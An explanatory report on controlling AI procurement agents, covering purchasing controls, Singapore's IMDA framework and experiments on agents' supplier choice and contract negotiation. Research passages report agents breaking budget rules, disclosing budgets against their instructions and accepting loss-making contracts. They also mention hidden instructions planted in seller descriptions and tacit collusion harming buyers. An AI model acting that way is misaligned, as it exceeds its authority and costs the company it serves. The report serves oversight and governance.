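# Governing AI agents in company procurement: permissions, records, performance review and human oversight

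## What do procurement agents do, and how did companies control buying before them?

Procurement is how a company buys goods and services from other companies, such as raw materials, machine parts, software, transport and cleaning. A purchase normally passes through several departments, because the people who need the goods seldom choose the supplier, and a third group pays the bill. Companies have recently begun to give some of this work to AI agents, called procurement agents. An AI agent is software that plans steps and carries them out with tools, such as a supplier database or an ordering system. It is built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text.

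Older purchasing software also acted without a person at each step. A stock system could reorder screws whenever the bin ran low, because a programmer had written that rule. With an agent, nobody writes the steps in advance. When a supplier sends an email, the language model processes it, and the agent's next action depends on the model's output. A company therefore cannot learn what its agent will do by reading the program. It has to limit what the agent can do and check records of what it did.

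The example throughout is an invented manufacturer. Its procurement agent handles 10,000 orders a year, most of them under EUR 1,000, for items such as gloves, drill bits and toner. The agent is now buying forty bearings for a conveyor. It has compared three quotes, for EUR 5,900, EUR 6,200 and EUR 6,700, and picked the one for EUR 6,200. The lowest quote came from a firm the manufacturer has never dealt with.

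### One purchase, from request to payment

The purchase of the bearings begins when a maintenance engineer files a request, which buyers call a requisition, for forty bearings of a given type, needed within three weeks and charged to the maintenance budget. Somebody checks that the budget has enough money and that the warehouse does not already have the bearings. Precoro (2026), which sells purchasing software, announced an agent for this intake step in October and markets its agents for the whole cycle from intake to payment.

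The next step is sourcing, which means finding possible suppliers, inviting offers and choosing among them. The buyer sends a request for quotation, a message that asks suppliers to state price and terms for specified goods. The quotes are rarely easy to compare. One supplier quotes per bearing, another quotes per box plus freight, and a third offers a discount for payment within ten days. Someone has to convert these quotes to a common basis before comparing them. *Procurement Is Buying AI and Forgetting to Redesign the Jobs* (Global Supply Chain Council, 2026) lists running quotation rounds and building comparison grids among the repetitive, well-documented tasks that AI takes over first. Procurement Magazine (2026) describes software that already does much of this work. It extracts the terms from uploaded quotes, applies discounts, identifies suppliers, checks compliance requirements and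 writes the requisition.

Once the quotes are side by side, the buyer sorts them into those to pursue, those to reject and those that need a colleague's opinion. This step, called supplier triage, is the first that requires judgment, because a low price may come with a late delivery or an unknown firm. The consultancy Deloitte describes agents that evaluate suppliers on cost, availability, compliance and risk, then trigger the purchase automatically. Some buyers also negotiate before awarding the order to a supplier. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

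Up to the award, the manufacturer has only asked questions. It commits itself to buy when it issues a purchase order. A buyer can throw away a poor comparison drafted by the agent, but once the supplier has accepted an order for the wrong bearings, the manufacturer must rely on the supplier's goodwill or pay to cancel.

The remaining steps are delivery and payment. Warehouse staff count the bearings and record what arrived, the supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department pays if the documents match. Deloitte's list also includes agents that choose the payment method, carry out transactions within set risk limits and reconcile invoices with purchase records.

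Most of these descriptions come from firms that sell the software or advise on it, so they are better evidence of what is on offer than of what works. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a set of agents designed for supermarket supply and tried as a proof of concept with a large chain. Separate agents watch stock levels, generate orders and deal with suppliers. Every purchase order includes a written justification for the choice of supplier. The agents do nearly all the work up to that point, but a manager must approve each order before the system confirms it. Vendors sometimes advertise more autonomy than this. In July the software firm Procurify added three agents to its product, and PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) repeats the label "fully agentic", though a customer can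 learn little from the label alone about who approves what.

### What an agent consists of

People in the field do not agree on a definition of an agent, but they describe its parts in much the same way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight. The language model is the central part. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits ("buy only what an employee has requested"). Memory holds information from earlier work, such as a supplier's late delivery in March. Planning and reasoning is the model's ability to produce a series of steps for a task. Tools connect the model to other systems, and protocols are the standard formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and each other. The last two parts, which IMDA added to the list in May 2026, are controls, such as access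 limits and human approvals, and logging, which records what the agent did.

These parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions, the engineer's request and the contents of the memory, and produces a text command, such as one to send a request for quotation to three firms. Ordinary software carries out the command through a tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command, until the task ends. Because the model alone can only produce text, the tools the company has connected determine whether that text can become an order for EUR 6,200. This is why so much of the control of agents concerns tools.

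IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for each. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent decide how to search the web and the supplier database but gives it no access to the ordering system. That agent has a good deal of autonomy but a small action-space, and the worst it can do is recommend the wrong bearings. A second agent that must follow a fixed written procedure but can send orders and release payments has little autonomy and a large action-space.

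The distinction matters because, in IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how much damage an error does, while its autonomy affects how likely an error is. A company can therefore make errors less likely by tightening the agent's instructions, and limit the damage by removing tools. Access to outside systems affects both likelihood and damage, and a procurement agent can hardly avoid it, since its work consists largely of reading messages from unfamiliar sellers. The extreme case is a computer-use agent, whose main tool is an ordinary computer with a browser. It can click and type wherever an employee could, so its action-space is very hard to state in advance.

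A company can also divide the work among several agents, such as one for quotes and another for orders, and give each only the permissions its task needs. This makes the system more complex. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), who work at the business-software company SAP, simulated firms with up to 200 mock agents in seven business areas, including procurement. The two coordination methods they tested did well when fewer than ten agents were available but scored lower when the software had to find the right ones among 200. The simulation did not involve a live purchasing system, so it provides little evidence of how often real orders would go wrong.

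### The controls that companies already had

Long before AI agents, companies worried that an employee might buy the wrong thing, pay too much or order from a relative. They responded with a few standard controls. Approved supplier lists and the matching of order, receipt and invoice apply to an agent with little change. Delegated authority, approval thresholds and segregation of duties depend much more on assumptions about the person who buys.

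An approved supplier list names the firms that a company has vetted, typically by checking things like bank details, insurance and quality certificates. Buyers may order only from firms on the list, so the manufacturer's agent could not accept the EUR 5,900 offer for the bearings until somebody had vetted the supplier. Software can check names against the list at any speed, so the control works much the same whether a person or an agent writes the order. People do the vetting, and the list's reliability depends on the rules about who may change it.

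Matching happens just before payment, when the accounts department compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of receipt and the supplier's invoice. If the manufacturer ordered forty bearings at EUR 155 each and received thirty-eight, an invoice for EUR 6,200 does not match, and the accounts department holds the payment or pays EUR 310 less. Companies automated this comparison long ago. A match shows that the company received what it ordered at the agreed price, but not that the order was right, and this limitation matters more when agents place orders. If the agent ordered the wrong bearings, all three documents list the wrong bearings and the payment goes through.

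Delegated authority is the power to commit the company, up to stated limits, that a person has received from someone higher up. A company might let a buyer sign for orders up to EUR 1,000 and a purchasing manager up to EUR 10,000, with the directors deciding above that. Under these limits, the order for bearings would go to the manager. The company also relies on the buyer being a person who can be identified, has a job to lose, can explain a strange order when asked, and will usually hesitate before one that is within the limit but plainly odd. An agent can have the same limit but provides none of these other safeguards, so a person has to be accountable for the authority it uses.

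An approval threshold is the order value above which a person must approve. Companies accept some risk on orders below it to save the cost of approvers' time. Both the threshold and the pace of human work kept that risk small. The manufacturer's 10,000 orders a year come to forty per working day, or one every twelve minutes. A buyer who misreads a price list at nine in the morning will have placed perhaps a dozen bad orders by lunch, and there is a fair chance that a colleague will notice. An agent with the same misreading could place hundreds in that time, each below the threshold, so the approval rule would not stop them.

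Thresholds also have an older weakness, because a buyer can split an order to stay below them. Seven orders of just under EUR 900 would buy the same bearings and never reach a manager who sees only orders above EUR 1,000. Auditors look for order splitting by people because it suggests they intended to evade the control. An agent might split orders without that intention, because its instructions stress quick delivery and small orders go through faster.

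Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one person can complete it. One employee requests the goods, a second orders them, a third confirms the delivery and a fourth pays. At least two of them would have to conspire to steal from the company, and people are reluctant to propose a crime to a colleague. If the manufacturer gives one agent access to the supplier register, the ordering system and the payment system, that protection disappears, even though the steps still look separate on the screen. Splitting the work between two agents restores the protection only in part, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same documents may well make the same mistake.

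IMDA says that AI agents in general make decisions so quickly that oversight mechanisms struggle to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it does harm. It does not think a company can solve this by having people watch continuously, because approvers who face a constant stream of requests tire of the alerts and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

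### How many companies use procurement agents

Surveys show high rates of AI adoption in procurement, but sellers of procurement software ran or paid for several of them. In September 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported on a survey in which 85% of procurement leaders were piloting or using AI and 73% had begun to deploy AI agents. The survey came from ORO Labs, which sells software for managing purchase requests, and covered more than 200 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

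Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026) draws on a larger survey, of 311 chief procurement officers and other senior procurement leaders, sponsored by ORO Labs and another vendor, Fairmarkit. According to ORO Labs' blog, 58% of organisations in that survey were running or piloting AI of any kind, a lower share than had begun to deploy agents in ORO Labs' own 2025 survey. The gap is probably due to differences in the companies surveyed, since ORO Labs asked only large ones, and in the questions, rather than a fall in AI use. "Begun to deploy" can mean one trial in one office. Neither percentage measures the share of orders that agents place, which is the figure that would matter most for control.

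The word "agent" adds to the uncertainty because vendors have a reason to use it broadly. A Procurement Magazine article quoting a co-founder of ORO Labs warns against passing off simple automation as agency.

Two surveys by the research firm Gartner, including one of 213 senior procurement leaders in March and April 2026, suggest that expectations have run ahead of changes in the work. According to the Global Supply Chain Council, 63% of senior leaders expect AI to improve procurement performance significantly within three years, but only 25% have redesigned jobs because of it. The executives also see less value from AI in purchasing costs than in other areas, according to *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026). The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement executives and buyers, and likewise found that internal gains tend to come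 before better terms from suppliers.

### Guidance from GEP and from Singapore

Advice on controlling these agents has appeared quickly, from vendors and from governments. GEP's *Governance* is an example from the trade. GEP sells procurement software, and the Chartered Institute of Procurement & Supply (CIPS), a professional body for buyers, published the article in 2026. It contains a roadmap of five points:

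1. Limit autonomy to well-defined domains. GEP would start with standardised sourcing rounds, routine analysis of bids and basic restocking, where errors are easy to detect and do limited harm.
2. Treat agents as managed actors. The company defines their authorisation levels and data access, logs and reviews what they do, and makes clear who is responsible for overseeing them.
3. Build existing governance into the agents' workflows, including audit trails, approval checkpoints, exception reports and a "kill switch" with which a manager can pause the agent.
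4. Keep human validation at critical points. Many leading organisations, by GEP's account, have agents recommend purchases without executing them, or check decisions against approved suppliers and price lists.
5. Shift leaders' attention from deploying agents to supervising them.

The points are sensible, but GEP offers no measurements to support them or its statement that the agents work "increasingly well". GEP argues that governance needs integration, not reinvention, but also warns that traditional control and oversight start to fail as autonomy grows. Both claims can be true of different controls. Matching needs little more than a connection to the agent's orders, whereas a threshold that relied on the pace of a human buyer needs an additional rule.

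Singapore's framework is broader, covering agents in any line of work and occasionally using procurement as an example. IMDA developed it, and the country's digital minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry's statement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than sixty companies, and updated it on 5 June.

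Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a note on the January version by the law firm Bird & Bird. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that a minister of state told Parliament in October 2026 that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them.

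IMDA divides its advice into four parts. The first is to assess and limit the risks before starting. The company decides whether the task suits an agent, restricts the agent's tools, and gives the agent its own identity so that the company can trace its actions. The second part is human accountability. The company allocates responsibility among its staff and vendors and chooses when a person must give approval, especially when an action is irreversible or the stakes are high. It should also audit whether those approvals still catch problems.

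The third part covers technical controls throughout the agent's life, with tests before deployment, a gradual introduction and monitoring afterwards. On 14 October 2026, Singapore added a starter kit for such tests, which covers the tools an agent uses and the data it accesses (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The fourth part covers the employees who work with the agent, who should know what it can do and which data it can reach, and need enough training to oversee it. IMDA also wants them to keep their own basic skills, since losing these can threaten business continuity. For example, a manufacturer whose buyers have not compared quotes in two years would find it hard to order bearings by hand if it had to switch the agent off.

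## What mistakes do agents make when they choose suppliers and negotiate?

The manufacturer's agent may have picked the EUR 6,200 quote for the bearings because it weighed price against the risk of an unknown firm, as a careful buyer would, or because that quote arrived first. One purchase isn't enough to tell, so researchers run the same choice thousands of times and change one thing at a time, such as the order of the offers or a single sentence in a description.

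Most of the experiments on choice tested consumer purchases, such as headphones and restaurant meals, rather than company purchases, and they used models from 2025 or earlier. The most detailed negotiation experiment, from July 2026, covers supply contracts and includes somewhat newer models. Better models have largely stopped making some errors, such as accepting a contract that loses money. Other errors, such as favouring an offer because of its position in a list, vary between models and have not declined steadily.

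### The first offer to arrive

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used synthetic data to simulate a market in which every customer and every business had an AI agent. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a building contractor. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

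The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal usually costs $20, its value is $40, so a complete order at $18 scores 22 (40 minus 18). An order at $15 from a restaurant without the required parking scores minus 15, because its fit is 0. A company's specification works similarly, since bearings of the wrong size are useless at any price.

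Every model in the test of proposal order chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. When agents choose this way, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its offer.

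A longer list of search results made the purchases worse. When the researchers raised the number of results from three to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figure may overstate the problem.) Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them but did no better. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so the agents were evidently much worse at making a shortlist than at using a good one.

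A request for quotation normally has a closing date, so a company can avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software hold the quotes until then and pass them to the agent together. The experiment more closely resembles open-ended sourcing, in which the agent searches the web and deals with offers as they come in.

### Place in a list

Even when the agent receives all the quotes at once, one of them has to come first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position with a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They covered eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each. In every version they randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and shuffled the products so that position could not be a sign of quality.

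Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose products from the top row more often, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

The researchers' statistical model shows how large a price increase this advantage can offset. It gives each product a score, and a higher score makes the product more likely to be chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, while price reduced it by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. The two effects cancel out when the price rises by a factor of e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, so a seller that moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales.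 The factor was about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data and no images, a format closer to what a purchasing system would pass to an agent. Telling the models to ignore position did little. When the researchers added an instruction to put price first, the models gave price more weight, but some of the position effect remained.

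The effect can also change without warning when a vendor updates its model. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the advantage moved from the bottom row to the top row. An update can therefore change a supplier's chances even if every offer stays the same.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found order effects that often ran the other way in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, an agent looked at two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. When the two products had equal ratings, most of the models showed a significant order effect, usually in favour of the product viewed second. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first. GPT-5 and o3, two of the stronger models, showed no significant effect in these matched pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5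 Pro did. Thirty people who chose between the original, unmatched pairs showed an effect of 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Since the position an agent favors varies with the model and the set-up, a company cannot correct for this bias by always listing the quotes in the same order. It can instead run the comparison several times with the quotes shuffled. If the winner changes with the order, the agent has no stable reason for its choice, and a buyer should look at the offers.

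### What a seller's sentence is worth

Sellers write their own offers, and they will learn which sentences persuade agents. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this effect in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They used the price premium at that point as the sentence's value to the seller.

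In the audit, the researchers ran 113,472 trials with seven models and 12 product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. They alternated which product came first and which one carried the sentence. The table gives the headphone premiums for three of the models.

| Sentence added to the offer | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
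| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

A supplier could add about EUR 800 to a EUR 6,200 quote for bearings by including a sentence about 10,000 customers, if that sentence had the same effect as it had on GPT-4o's choice of headphones. This is only an illustration, because Buecheler and colleagues tested no industrial goods and warn that the exact percentages shift by several points with the wording of the task.

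Some premiums may be reasonable. Ten thousand customers are some evidence that a product works, and a human buyer might pay a little for that. The premium in the last row of the table is harder to defend, because both sentences state the same fact. GPT-4o's premium did depend on what the recommendation said. A recommendation from suitable experts was worth about 22%, while a sentence about audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. Claude Sonnet also favoured the recommended product at equal prices, but its figures are low because a small price difference was enough to reverse the choice.

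The effect of a promotional sentence also depends on how close the offers are. Cherep and colleagues added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of two products. When ratings and prices matched, the line raised the chance of selection by 62 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for GPT-5. In the original pairs, which differed in price and rating, it raised the chance by 31 points for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-5. Human participants, who saw only the original pairs, shifted by about 10 points. An agent that follows a slogan to break an exact tie costs the company little. The effect on the original pairs is more concerning, and it was considerably smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o.

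Resistance to false claims also improved. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses invent awards, certificates and customer reviews. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more payments to the businesses that lied. Some business descriptions also contained hidden instructions to the agent, which is a security problem more than an error of judgment.

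### Offers written by AI, and familiar names

Suppliers can also use a language model to write their offers. In another test, Allouah and colleagues recorded how often the buying agent chose each of eight products in 200 trials. They gave a second model the sales shares and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal more to the agent, without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same shuffled positions.

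The rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying model, but some gains in the rest were large, including one of 23.6 points for a phone cover.

This does not prove that models favour text because AI wrote it. The rewriting model had seen which products sold and was told to appeal to the buyer, so a human copywriter with the same information might have done as well. Buecheler and colleagues also found that twelve truthful rewrites of one description, all by a language model, were worth premiums ranging from 2.3% to 8.0% with GPT-4o. Whatever the cause, buyers face the risk that a supplier that tests its wording against common models may win orders without improving its price or its goods.

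A supplier's name can have a similar effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models on pairs of equivalent items that differed only in their stated source. The models often favoured particular news outlets, journals or shops. Some of these preferences were reasonable, such as choosing Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. A procurement agent may likewise favour a well-known distributor over a small factory with the same offer. Most makers of bearings are probably too obscure for this to matter much, and a company can remove the names before the agent compares offers.

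### Stated criteria, and the step from shopping to company buying

Instructions did not always change models' choices as intended. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among real Amazon sellers of the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on cost. In a separate news task, the researchers told models not to favour any source, but this had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

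Cherep and colleagues gave models short descriptions of the customer. When the customer was described as distrusting experts, recommendations lost nearly all their effect. When the customer was described as being on a tight budget, the models chose almost entirely on price. So a model can follow an instruction about a visible feature of an offer, such as its price or a recommendation. A general request to be unbiased, or to ignore the order of the list, works much less well.

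A stated criterion also had either close to total effect or almost none. Company buyers often want to balance criteria, such as 60% weight on price and 40% on delivery, and these results give little reason to expect a model to apply such weights accurately. It is safer to have the agent extract the facts from each quote and ordinary software calculate the score.

The shopping experiments probably overstate some problems for company buying and miss others. Allouah and colleagues told their agent that the customer had no particular requirements, so position and badges could easily determine its choice. A request for forty bearings of a given type within three weeks leaves less room for such influence. Bearings also do not come with star ratings, although quotes contain close equivalents, such as certificates and lists of well-known customers.

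In these experiments, the shopper's agent saw a few tidy facts on one screen. A company's agent first has to find the facts in emails and attachments and put the quotes on a common basis. The experiments didn't test that work, or the handling of warranty terms and late-delivery penalties, where a wrong choice can cost more than the difference in price. The effects of the order in which products appear seem the most likely to carry over, since they persisted in plain lists and under different instructions. The premiums for particular sentences depend on the product and the model.

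### How agents bargain over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, come closer to company buying. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) They ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of AI agents over a contract with two terms, a quantity and a total payment. The seller produces the goods for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, at 80 units on average, or low, at 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The profits are:

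buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

Expected sales are below average demand, because the buyer cannot sell more than it has ordered or more than its customers want. When demand is high, the two sides make the most combined profit if the buyer orders 80 units. The buyer can then expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,560, and production costs $2,400, which leaves about $2,160 to divide. The two sides split this evenly if the buyer pays the supplier $3,480. If the buyer pays $4,700, it should expect to lose $140.

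Bargaining is difficult because only the buyer knows whether its demand is high or low. A buyer with high demand can gain by posing as one with low demand, since the seller would then ask for less. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's instructions include a discount factor that reduces the value of any profit with each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 is worth $900 if the agents agree in round two and $810 in round three.

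As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows its best strategy given the other's and draws correct conclusions from the other's offers. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand, and the two sides settle in the first round. When the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand accepts. A buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer, and they settle in the second round. Negotiations in this equilibrium take 1.25 rounds on average.

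The researchers tested a flagship model, a middle model and an older model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main part of the experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of these negotiations. Before any deduction for delay, they obtained 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit. The flagship models obtained the largest share, 98.9%, and the older models obtained 91.0%. Most of the shortfall came from poor contract terms, such as the wrong quantity, and about a quarter came from failed negotiations.

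But the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average, and the flagship models took longer than the older ones. Once the discount factors are applied, the agents kept only 66.2% of the highest possible joint profit, against 96.4% in the benchmark. Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8%. One cause was the sellers' opening offer, which suited neither of the two types of buyer. Sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between high and low demand, instead of making an offer designed to separate the two types.

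The losses from delay are the least likely of these results to apply to company procurement. Liang and Xu chose the discount factors, and they describe the discounted figures as a stress test. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round does a company almost no harm unless something slows the exchange, such as a manager having to approve each counteroffer. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions, the agents took even more rounds (4.02, up from 3.39) and reached equally efficient contracts.

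The game also leaves out much of a real buyer's bargaining power. The manufacturer has two other quotes for the bearings and can walk away from any one supplier, whereas these agents had no alternative to a deal. They also received the profit formulas and knew how patient the other side was, and a real supplier is unlikely to disclose either.

### Who gets the better terms

How the buyer and seller split the profit depended heavily on the model's provider. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer got 91.4%. That result could equally come from a strong buyer or a weak seller, so it doesn't show on its own that Qwen3-Max is an excellent buying agent.

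Liang and Xu ran another 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different providers. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the other two. Gemini-3-Pro, which had split the profit almost evenly with a copy of itself, took 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Testing a model against itself is therefore a poor way to predict how it will do against a supplier's agent that runs on a different model.

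Within one provider's range, the more capable model usually did better. A GPT-5.2 buyer obtained 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer obtained 41.9%. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Liang and Xu describe it, employees let agents running on Claude models trade their personal belongings, with no person involved in the bargaining. There too, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The goods were real, which is rare in this research, but trading belongings with colleagues is very different from negotiating a supply contract. In negotiations between models from different providers, however, Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller despite being highly capable.

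In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what a weaker agent costs its owner. Their agents haggled over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the list price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers paired nine models with one another in both roles, using 50 products and five budget levels. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, and weaker sellers accepted 7% to 14% less. Property dominates these averages, since the mean payment was about $1.4 million, but the larger loss for sellers suggests that a better model may be worth more to the supplier than to the buyer.

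#### The effect of instructions

An agent's instructions can matter as much as the model. In the supply-contract game, the buyer's share was 70.9% when the instructions made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and 40.2% when they made the seller patient and the buyer very impatient. The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%, so all nine models settled closer to an even split than predicted. A company would therefore get less than the predicted share from its agent when its bargaining position is strong, and more when its position is weak.

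Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. But the four factors in their calculation explain only 15.4% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The other 84.6% came from chance and from factors the calculation omits, including the provider.

When delay cost the company little, five of the nine models did better on average as buyers if their instructions understated the company's patience. As sellers, all nine did best when the instructions stated it accurately. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while most other models' shares hardly changed. A company would have to test such settings on its own model, because their effects on buyers varied between models.

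Zhu and colleagues found that buying agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. For the same products, the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. When the budget was above the list price, several models sometimes paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the agent disclosed it, against its instructions. A company that puts its EUR 10,000 approval limit into the agent's instructions may therefore pay higher prices. It could instead give the agent only a target price and enforce the limit through a runtime check, so that the agent cannot reveal the limit.

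### Collusion without an agreement

If suppliers also use AI agents, the two sides' agents might settle into a pattern that harms the buyer. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, studied a related danger, in which an online marketplace and its sellers both profit from the errors of a buyer's agent. The collusion is "vertical" because the marketplace and the sellers are at different levels of the trade, and "tacit" because they make no agreement.

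The simulation had one marketplace, six sellers and one buying agent. The marketplace and the sellers used a learning program that repeats whatever has earned money. The marketplace could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid for a good position, and sellers could also adjust their descriptions. The buying agent was a formula rather than a language model. It added up quality, price and a set of biases. Affonso took the size of those biases from earlier experiments, including one by Allouah and colleagues.

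After 20,000 rounds in which both the marketplace and the sellers learned, the buyers' benefit (quality minus price) was 37.1% lower than in a fair market. When only the marketplace learned, the loss was 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, buyers were 9.6% better off, because the better sellers could afford better descriptions and the marketplace still ranked by quality. If the two effects were independent, the combined loss would be 17.4%. The actual loss was more than twice that, because the best positions went to sellers who paid for them, and their descriptions then turned those positions into sales.

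The sellers' methods harmed buyers only when the marketplace ranked entirely by payment. At every other setting Affonso tested, they helped buyers slightly. The result depends on the formula and largely disappears without the position bias, so it shows only what could happen if agents have such a bias. It also provides little evidence about direct collusion, in which a buying agent and a supplier's agent favour each other at the company's expense. The manufacturer has most reason to worry about Affonso's case when it buys gloves and toner on a marketplace that sells its top positions.

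### Errors that better models make less often

Models have improved most clearly on tasks with one right answer. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheaper one in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still failed about 9% of the time when the price was only slightly lower. All the models did better when the difference was 10%. The instructions did not say that price mattered, so the test was harder than a company's task needs to be. When the researchers specified a budget, colour or brand, the latest models made almost no errors.

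Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate prices and told the buying agents to reject any deal above their budget. Qwen2.5-7B broke this rule in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The stronger models broke it in less than 3% of cases, but the best negotiator, o3, had a higher rate (2.7%) than GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest (0.4%). These violations occurred only when the budget was below the list price.

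The supply-contract experiment shows the largest improvement. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, but one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of the older models' negotiations, 0.6% of the middle models' and none of the flagships'. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini, which had a failure rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third older model, is a reasoning model and had a rate of 2.9%.

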